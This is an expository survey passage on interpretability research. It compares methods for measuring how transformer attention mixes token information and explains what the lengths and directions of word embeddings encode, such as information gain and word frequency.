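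Removing A from the sum moves the sum by exactly 4, the length of A, so ‖αf(x)‖ still measures how far a head's output would move if one token's contribution disappeared and everything else stayed the same. The norm doesn't show whether the rest of the model would respond to that movement. Even a short vector may matter if the model is sensitive to its direction, as with the attention sink in LLaMA that points slightly against the other tokens' vectors.

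The 2021 mixing ratio avoids part of the problem because it adds up the vectors from all the other tokens before taking the length. It therefore accounts for cancellation among those vectors, but not between their sum and the token's own vector. A map that gives each token a separate length ignores both kinds of cancellation.

### Effective attention and gradients

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, addressed cancellation a year before the first norm paper by correcting the attention weights. If A, B and C were the transformed vectors of three tokens, a head could raise the first weight by 0.03 and the second by 0.04 without changing its output, because the additions of 0.12 and −0.12 cancel. In BERT, each head's transformed vectors lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. When an input is somewhat longer than 64 tokens, infinitely many sets of positive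 weights that add up to 1 generally give the same output. This result states exactly, for a single head, the worry in Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper.

Brunner and colleagues proposed to subtract the part of the weights that cancels out. If the rows of T are the transformed vectors and W is the grid of attention weights, they split W into two parts,

W = W∥ + W⊥, with W∥ T = 0

and called W⊥ the effective attention. On the Wikipedia data, the peak of attention on [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the norm-based result. In their reply, Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that the correction depends on the length of the input: below 64 tokens there is usually nothing to subtract, however short the vector of [SEP] may be. It also removes only what cancels completely and takes no account of scale otherwise. A further drawback is that effective weights can be negative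 and need not add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) modifies the projection so that they do add up to 1.

Another common choice is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if an input vector changed slightly. Kobayashi and colleagues objected in 2020 that this repeats the mistake of reading weights alone. In a sum b = Σ k a, the gradient with respect to a is k, whatever the size of a. They admitted that the example is simpler than a real attention head. The objection applies to plain gradients but not to methods that multiply the gradient by the input, such as integrated gradients, which the team later used for the feed-forward block.

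### Distance to the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the 2021 decomposition but replaced the length. Their method, ALTI, asks how close each token's vector t_j comes to the whole output y:

c_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − t_j‖₁)

and then divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1. The subscript 1 means that they add up the absolute values of the entries without squaring them, which makes extreme entries less dominant. In the example above, ‖y‖₁ is 3. A is at distance 5 from the output and B at distance 6, so both score 0, and C gets the entire credit.

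To combine layers, they used Abnar and Zuidema's rollout, which multiplies the grids of successive layers to follow every path from an input token to a final vector. They tested the result by deleting the tokens each method ranked as important, which should lower the probability of the model's answer if the ranking is right. For BERT on short film reviews, the average drop was 0.30 with distances and 0.13 with lengths when both used the ordinary squared norm. Distances did better on all four data sets and in all three models. Because nothing else differed between the two methods, this is good evidence that using length alone discards useful information. But deletion also produces broken sentences unlike those the model was trained on, which may account for part of the drop in probability.

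Ali Modarressi and colleagues extended the decomposition in two methods. GlobEnc (2022) adds the second normalization to the 2021 measure, skips the feed-forward network and combines the layers by rollout. On the same film reviews, GlobEnc's drop was 0.17, against 0.32 for ALTI in its usual form. DecompX (2023) carries the separate vectors through the whole model, using a linear approximation of the activation function, and measures each token's contribution to the score of the final prediction. DecompX answers the objection about direction better, because rollout keeps only one number per pair of tokens in each layer, while the vectors DecompX carries forward can still cancel later.

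### Removing a token's value vector

Mohebbi and colleagues gave up splitting the output and removed something instead. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vector of token j to zero in every head of a layer while the layer updates token i. The queries, keys and attention weights stay as they were. The layer then runs to its end, including the feed-forward block, and the score is the change in direction of the result:

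C_ij = 1 − cos(x̃_i without j, x̃_i)

Applied to the bare sum of A, B and C, the three approaches disagree about the order:

| Vector | Length | ALTI share | Change in direction when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 0) | 4 | 0% | 0.88 |
| B = (−3, 0) | 3 | 0% | 0.20 |
| C = (0, 2) | 2 | 100% | 0.55 |

None of these columns is simply wrong. A is vital in that the sum would point in a different direction without it, although it mostly offsets B.

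For a test on real models, Mohebbi and colleagues used sentences in which one word determines the right answer, such as "The pictures of Martha [do/does] not disgust Anne", where the verb depends on *pictures*. BERT gets nearly all of these right, so a good measure should show it using the decisive word. They checked this in three ways. First, they looked at how much of each measure's total went to the decisive word. Attention weights gave it even less than random scores did, while Value Zeroing pointed to it more strongly than the other measures of context mixing. Second, they trained a classifier to tell singular from plural from the hidden verb's vector in each layer, and compared its success with how strongly the measure pointed to the decisive word there. Third, they compared the scores, combined over all layers, with the effect of blanking out each input word. The classifier and the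 blanking-out test gave these rank correlations for BERT before any further training on the task:

| Measure | With the classifier, by layer | With blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Norms, attention only | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Norms, with residual connection and normalization | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The 2020 measure was much better than the weights at identifying which words the model relied on. The 2021 measure covers more of the layer but did worse than the 2020 one, probably because the token's own old vector dominates the total and hides differences among the other words. Mohebbi and colleagues raised the same objection to the mixing ratio.

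Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, but at 0.26 it was still low. The test may also favour methods based on removal, because blanking out words is itself a kind of removal. Removing one token at a time can also miss information that two tokens share. If two tokens each add (1, 1), removing either one changes the sum from (2, 2) to (1, 1), which has the same direction, so both tokens score 0. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) nevertheless used the method to trace which words in a text shape the vector of a target word.

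These comparisons used BERT and its relatives, so they are now mostly of historical interest. The clearest causal evidence about vector length in more recent models comes from the 2026 experiments on attention sinks, which altered value vectors and showed that some short ones matter while others hardly matter.

Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic combine decomposition with intervention in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced attribution graphs. They replace the feed-forward blocks with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They also fix the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values for the given input. This makes everything between two features linear, so each connection in the graph gets a positive or negative number for what one feature adds to the input of another. Unlike a norm, this number takes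 direction into account. They then check parts of the graph by changing features in the original model.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to the attention scores, which they split into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token being updated and one at the token it attends to.

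## What the length of a word vector records

Yokoi's JST project began with a puzzle about the length of static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Adding the vectors for *woman* and *royal* gives roughly the vector for *queen*. In such a sum, length acts as a weight. If one vector has length 4 and another, at right angles to it, has length 1, their sum points within 15 degrees of the longer one. Yet the training procedure does not specify which words are important.

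Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues (2020) had already shown in *Word Rotator's Distance* that this weighting is useful. They scaled every word vector to length 1 before adding, then compared the resulting sentence similarities with human ratings on STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs. Without the lengths, the correlation with the ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.63 for word2vec, from 0.70 to 0.56 for fastText and from 0.54 to 0.46 for GloVe, three widely used sets of static embeddings. Including length made comparisons of single words worse. On one set of word pairs, the angle between word2vec vectors correlated with human judgements at 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the straight-line distance between them.

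The straight-line distance does worse because it mixes the two properties. For vectors of lengths λ and λ′ at an angle θ,

‖w − w′‖² = (λ − λ′)² + 2λλ′(1 − cos θ)

The vectors of two words that mean nearly the same can therefore be far apart because one is longer. In word2vec, *noodle* is closer in angle to *pho*, a Vietnamese noodle dish, than to *snack*, but *snack* is closer in straight-line distance.

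This was a problem for Word Mover's Distance, a 2015 method by Matt Kusner and colleagues. It treats each sentence as a set of equal piles of earth, one at each word's vector, and finds the smallest total distance the earth must travel to turn one sentence's piles into the other's. In Word Rotator's Distance, Yokoi and colleagues instead set the size of each pile to the word's share of the total vector length, λ_i / Σ_j λ_j, and the distance between two words to 1 − cos θ. On STS-B, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.67 to 0.71 for word2vec, from 0.64 to 0.69 for fastText and from 0.66 to 0.68 for GloVe. The correlation reached 0.76 to 0.78 when they first adjusted the vectors with techniques from earlier work on sentence vectors, one of which shrinks the vectors of frequent words.

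The adjustment matters more than the new distance. The old method with explicit frequency weights already reached 0.74 to 0.75. In the final tests with GloVe, deleting words like *the* and *of* raised the old method's score from 0.52 to 0.70, while the new method without adjustments scored 0.54. So the raw lengths contain information about importance, but for GloVe they help much less than a list of words to ignore.

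### From length to information gain

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, proposed a definition of this importance. Take all the words that occur near a word w in a corpus and compare their frequencies with those in the corpus at large. The information gain of w is the KL divergence between the two:

KL(w) = Σ_c p(c|w) log( p(c|w) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the overall share of the word c, and p(c|w) is its share among the neighbours of w. Suppose a language has three context words with overall shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A word with exactly these surroundings has an information gain of 0. A word whose neighbours are split 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has

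0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.84

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In the corpus that Oyama and colleagues used, *the* has an information gain of 0.04 and *dicrostonyx*, a genus of lemmings, 10.31.

Their theorem concerns skip-gram with negative sampling, the training method behind word2vec. Each word gets two vectors, u for when it is the word in the middle and v for when it is a neighbour. For every real neighbour c of w, the procedure draws a few random words from a distribution q, which favours frequent words. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product u_w · v_c separates real neighbours from random ones. If training succeeds perfectly with ν random words per real one, the vectors satisfy

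p(c|w) = ν q(c) exp(u_w · v_c)

This makes the neighbour distributions members of an exponential family, a set of distributions that all come from one base distribution by multiplying it by the exponential of a linear function. Within such a family, the KL divergence between two members that are close together is about half the squared distance between their parameters, provided one measures distance in the right units. The parameters here are the word vectors. The corpus at large has no vector of its own, but its distribution is the frequency-weighted average of all the words' distributions, so Oyama and colleagues used the frequency-weighted average ū of the word vectors in its place. The result is

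2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − ū)ᵀ G (u_w − ū) = ‖G^½ (u_w − ū)‖²

where G is the covariance matrix of the context vectors v, again weighted by frequency. In words, one moves the origin to the average word, rescales the space by G^½, and the squared length of the vector is then about twice the information gain.

For a perfectly trained model, the right-hand side is the variance, over the words of the corpus, of log(p(c|w)/p(c)). A word whose neighbours follow the same distribution as the corpus overall has a log ratio of 0 everywhere and a vector of length 0. For the word with neighbours split 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the variance is 1.31, while twice the information gain is 1.68. The approximation is noticeably off because this word's neighbours are distributed very differently from the average. With a split of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, the two numbers are closer, at 0.0154 and 0.0167.

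So the theorem needs well-trained vectors, an origin at the right place and a word that is not too unusual. Oyama and colleagues met the last condition by fitting their lines only to the 1,820 words that occur more than 1,000 times in 17 million words of English. Among these, the squared length of the raw vector accounted for 83% of the variation in information gain. Two rival measures, one of them the logarithm of word frequency, each accounted for about 40%. The slope for raw vectors was only 0.048, so raw length ranks words roughly by information gain but doesn't give that gain in nats. The theory predicts a slope of 1 after centring and rescaling. The measured slope was 1.38, or 0.91 when they used the average of *the*, *of* and *and* as the origin.

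The relationship does not hold when the vectors get too little training. On all of English Wikipedia, 100 passes through the text reproduced the straight line, but 10 passes did not, because the vectors of words that occurred fewer than 100 times were too short.

### Removing the effect of frequency

Rare words have high information gain partly because they have so few neighbours to count. A word that occurs 10 times has at most 200 neighbours within ten places on either side. That is too few to match the overall word frequencies of a 254,000-word vocabulary, so the word's surroundings would look unusual even if they were random.

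To measure this bias, Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus, which keeps every word's frequency but destroys its associations. Any information gain that remains is sampling error, so they averaged it over ten shuffles and subtracted the average from the original value. Retraining the vectors on every shuffled corpus would have taken too long, so they corrected each word's squared length by subtracting the third-percentile squared length among words of similar frequency.

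The correction made squared length much better at telling proper nouns from verbs. A randomly chosen proper noun had a higher raw squared length than a randomly chosen verb 66% of the time, and a higher corrected squared length 84% of the time. For proper nouns against adjectives, the figure rose from 63% to 73%. The word lists were rough, because the corpus doesn't distinguish capital from lowercase letters and words like *storm* and *haven* counted as proper nouns.

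They also tested whether length can pick out the more general word in pairs like *cat* and *munchkin*, a breed of cat. General words fit into many surroundings, so they should have shorter vectors. The difficulty is that general words are usually also more frequent, and a method that merely picks the frequent word looks good until one separates the cases (accuracy in percent, averaged over four data sets):

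| Measure | General word more frequent | General word less frequent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Information gain | 96.5 | 17.8 | 57.2 |
| Squared length | 94.1 | 24.9 | 59.5 |
| Information gain, corrected | 65.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| Squared length, corrected | 75.9 | 61.8 | 68.8 |

Before the correction, both measures mostly reflected word frequency. After it, they did better than chance in both cases, though 69% is modest compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

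A third test, on keywords, used only information gain, because a single document is too short to train vectors on. Oyama and colleagues ranked the words in each document by information gain times frequency and checked how high the human-chosen keywords ranked. This method did better than ranking by frequency on 10 of 15 data sets, including most of those with full articles. It did worse on all three collections of abstracts, where words have few neighbours to count.

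### Why the training objective matters

A language model's last layer also turns dot products into probabilities, so the same mathematics should apply to contextualized embeddings. The information gain of such a vector is how far the model's prediction at that position departs from its average prediction. Oyama and colleagues tested this on 2,000 sentences. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that a straight line explains, with and without the rescaling by G^½:

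| Model | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

They concluded that an approximately linear relationship appears to hold overall. That seems generous, since only RoBERTa without rescaling scores above one half, and the rescaling the theory calls for made the results worse for two of the four models. They also report cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.98 between the two sets of numbers, but any two lists of positive numbers with moderate spread have a high cosine similarity.

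*Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect that the link between vector length and informativeness can reverse outside word2vec, depending on the training objective. It distinguishes two families of models by what a model predicts when the dot products carry no information. In one family, which includes skip-gram with negative sampling, the model predicts words at their real frequencies, and longer vectors belong to more informative words. In the other, which includes ordinary next-word training, the model gives every word the same probability. The dot products must then account for differences in word frequency, which makes the vectors of frequent, uninformative words long.

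Their remedy is to process the vectors after training. Whitening means subtracting the average vector and then rescaling the space so that the vectors spread equally in all directions. People usually compute the average over the vocabulary, counting each word once, although *the* is more than a million times as frequent as *isotropy*. Yokoi and colleagues weighted every average by word frequency instead. These are the correlations with human ratings on STS-B, times 100:

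| Processing | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Centring, each word counted once | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Centring, by frequency | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Whitening, each word counted once | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Whitening, by frequency | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Among the 500 most frequent words in GloVe, vector length tracked informativeness after frequency-weighted whitening but not after ordinary whitening. Weighting by frequency moves the average vector close to the vectors of frequent words, so subtracting it leaves those words with short vectors.

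In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied the output vectors, one per word, that Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models use to score the next word. In all of these models, they found a single direction d along which words line up by the logarithm of their frequency. Rare words have long vectors if the origin lies at the frequent end of that line, and frequent words do if it lies at the rare end. Length alone therefore can't show whether a word is far from the origin because of its frequency or its meaning.

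The models also use the direction. Liu and colleagues split the vector y from which a model predicts the next word into λd and a remainder at right angles to it, which gives

p(word | context) ∝ p(word)^λ · L(word)

where p(word) is the word's overall frequency and L(word) comes from the remainder. With λ = 1, a word that is 100 times as frequent as another starts with a hundredfold advantage; with λ = 0.5, a tenfold one. λ fell as coherent text accumulated, stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, and jumped when the text switched to a different article. Lowering it improved a small Llama model's results on school mathematics problems, while raising it or pushing along random directions made them worse. The prediction-head bias in GPT-2 gives frequent words a constant bonus, whereas here the bonus depends on how much the context reveals.

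Vector lengths measured directly in a language model do not follow information gain either. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots length against frequency in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, early in training. The output vectors get longer as frequency rises to about 10,000 occurrences, then get shorter. When the model has separate input vectors, their lengths have barely changed from their random starting values, so they record almost nothing about the words.

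The theorem also does not directly explain why rare tokens have longer transformed vectors f(x) in BERT. It covers the vectors a model uses to predict words, while f(x) comes from an attention head's own matrices.

### Weighting words in sentence encoders

Sentence encoders turn a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search. Developers usually make them from a model like BERT by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* that this training resembles the word2vec task. A text that matches one containing the word w tends to contain words that go with w, while an unrelated text contains words at their overall frequencies. How well w separates the two depends on its information gain.

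To test this, they measured each word's contribution to the sentence vector with integrated gradients, which Kobayashi and colleagues also used for the feed-forward block. With the vector of BERT's [CLS] marker as the sentence vector, information gain explained none of the variation in these contributions before contrastive training and 31–32% after it, across three training methods. For RoBERTa, the figure rose from 2% to 28–30%. Training increased the weight of nouns such as *guitar* and *horse* and reduced that of *is* and the full stop.

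The one exception was BERT with its token vectors averaged into a sentence vector, where information gain explained 24% of the variation before training and 23% after, although the slope doubled. Kurita and colleagues' proof compares sentences by dot product, while most encoders use the angle, and it leaves out how the Transformer mixes context. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, but information gain left about two thirds of the variation in them unexplained.

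Optimizing static vectors for sentences changes them in a similar way. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), proper nouns have the longest vectors on average, and the correlation between length and frequency rank rises from 0.39 to 0.49 during the processing.

Many encoders form the text's vector by mean pooling, a plain average of the final token vectors. It is hard to beat: *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), a report on a Google text encoder, found that it did better than a learned attention mechanism for weighting the tokens. Yet averaging throws away how the token vectors are spread out, so two quite different texts could end up with the same vector. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens with the score

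(1 − d_μ) d_Σ

where d_μ is the distance between the two averages and d_Σ the distance between the two spreads, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is high when the averages agree but the spreads differ. Over pairs of Wikipedia texts it averaged 0.396 for BERT, but only 0.029 and 0.018 for E5 and GTE, two encoders built from BERT. One encoder built from a smaller model, MiniLM, got worse (0.242 to 0.313). Across 12 models, a lower score went with better results on a standard set of 41 tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.68.

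The loss is small because the trained encoders place the token vectors of a text close together, which leaves little spread to lose. Attention pulls the vectors together in both BERT and GTE, but in GTE's last layer the differences that the residual connection carries forward are much smaller relative to the average vector. It is still not known why contrastive training has this effect.

If all the final vectors of a text in such an encoder are nearly the same, they also have nearly the same length, so *guitar* and *is* get nearly equal weight in the average. In that case, the weighting that Kurita and colleagues found must happen earlier, while the layers mix information between tokens.

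### What direction adds

A vector's length is a single number. It may indicate that *animal* is more general than *spaniel*, but not that a spaniel is an animal rather than a vehicle. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for information about which category a concept belongs to in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, using chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia.

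For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the lower concept's vector to the higher concept's vector. They then ran the map backwards to get a direction for each higher concept, such as "part of Japan", and scaled it to length 1. To classify a new word with vector a, they chose the concept whose direction v gave the largest dot product v · a. Doubling the length of a doubles all these products and doesn't change the chosen concept, so the classification depends only on the direction of a.

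For Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent in 52% of cases for research topics, 68% for places, 72% for organisms, 89% for people and 93% for organizations. Sakata and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly when asked, so these figures show how much of the model's knowledge the method can recover. In one of the odder mistakes, the method correctly placed *dolphin* among the cetaceans but then classed it as a fish.

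They also edited the vectors. When they subtracted the direction for "baseball player" from the vector for Hank Aaron and added the one for "soccer player", the model called Aaron a soccer player. A similar edit did not make it call LeBron James a tennis player. The edits succeeded in 57% to 67% of cases for four of the five subjects, and in 35% for research topics. On examples that all four models knew, edits worked much less often on the largest model, Qwen3 14B, succeeding in 12% of cases for organisms.

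The information occupied about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. The sets of directions for places and people were largely different, but general and specific concepts were arranged similarly within each set.
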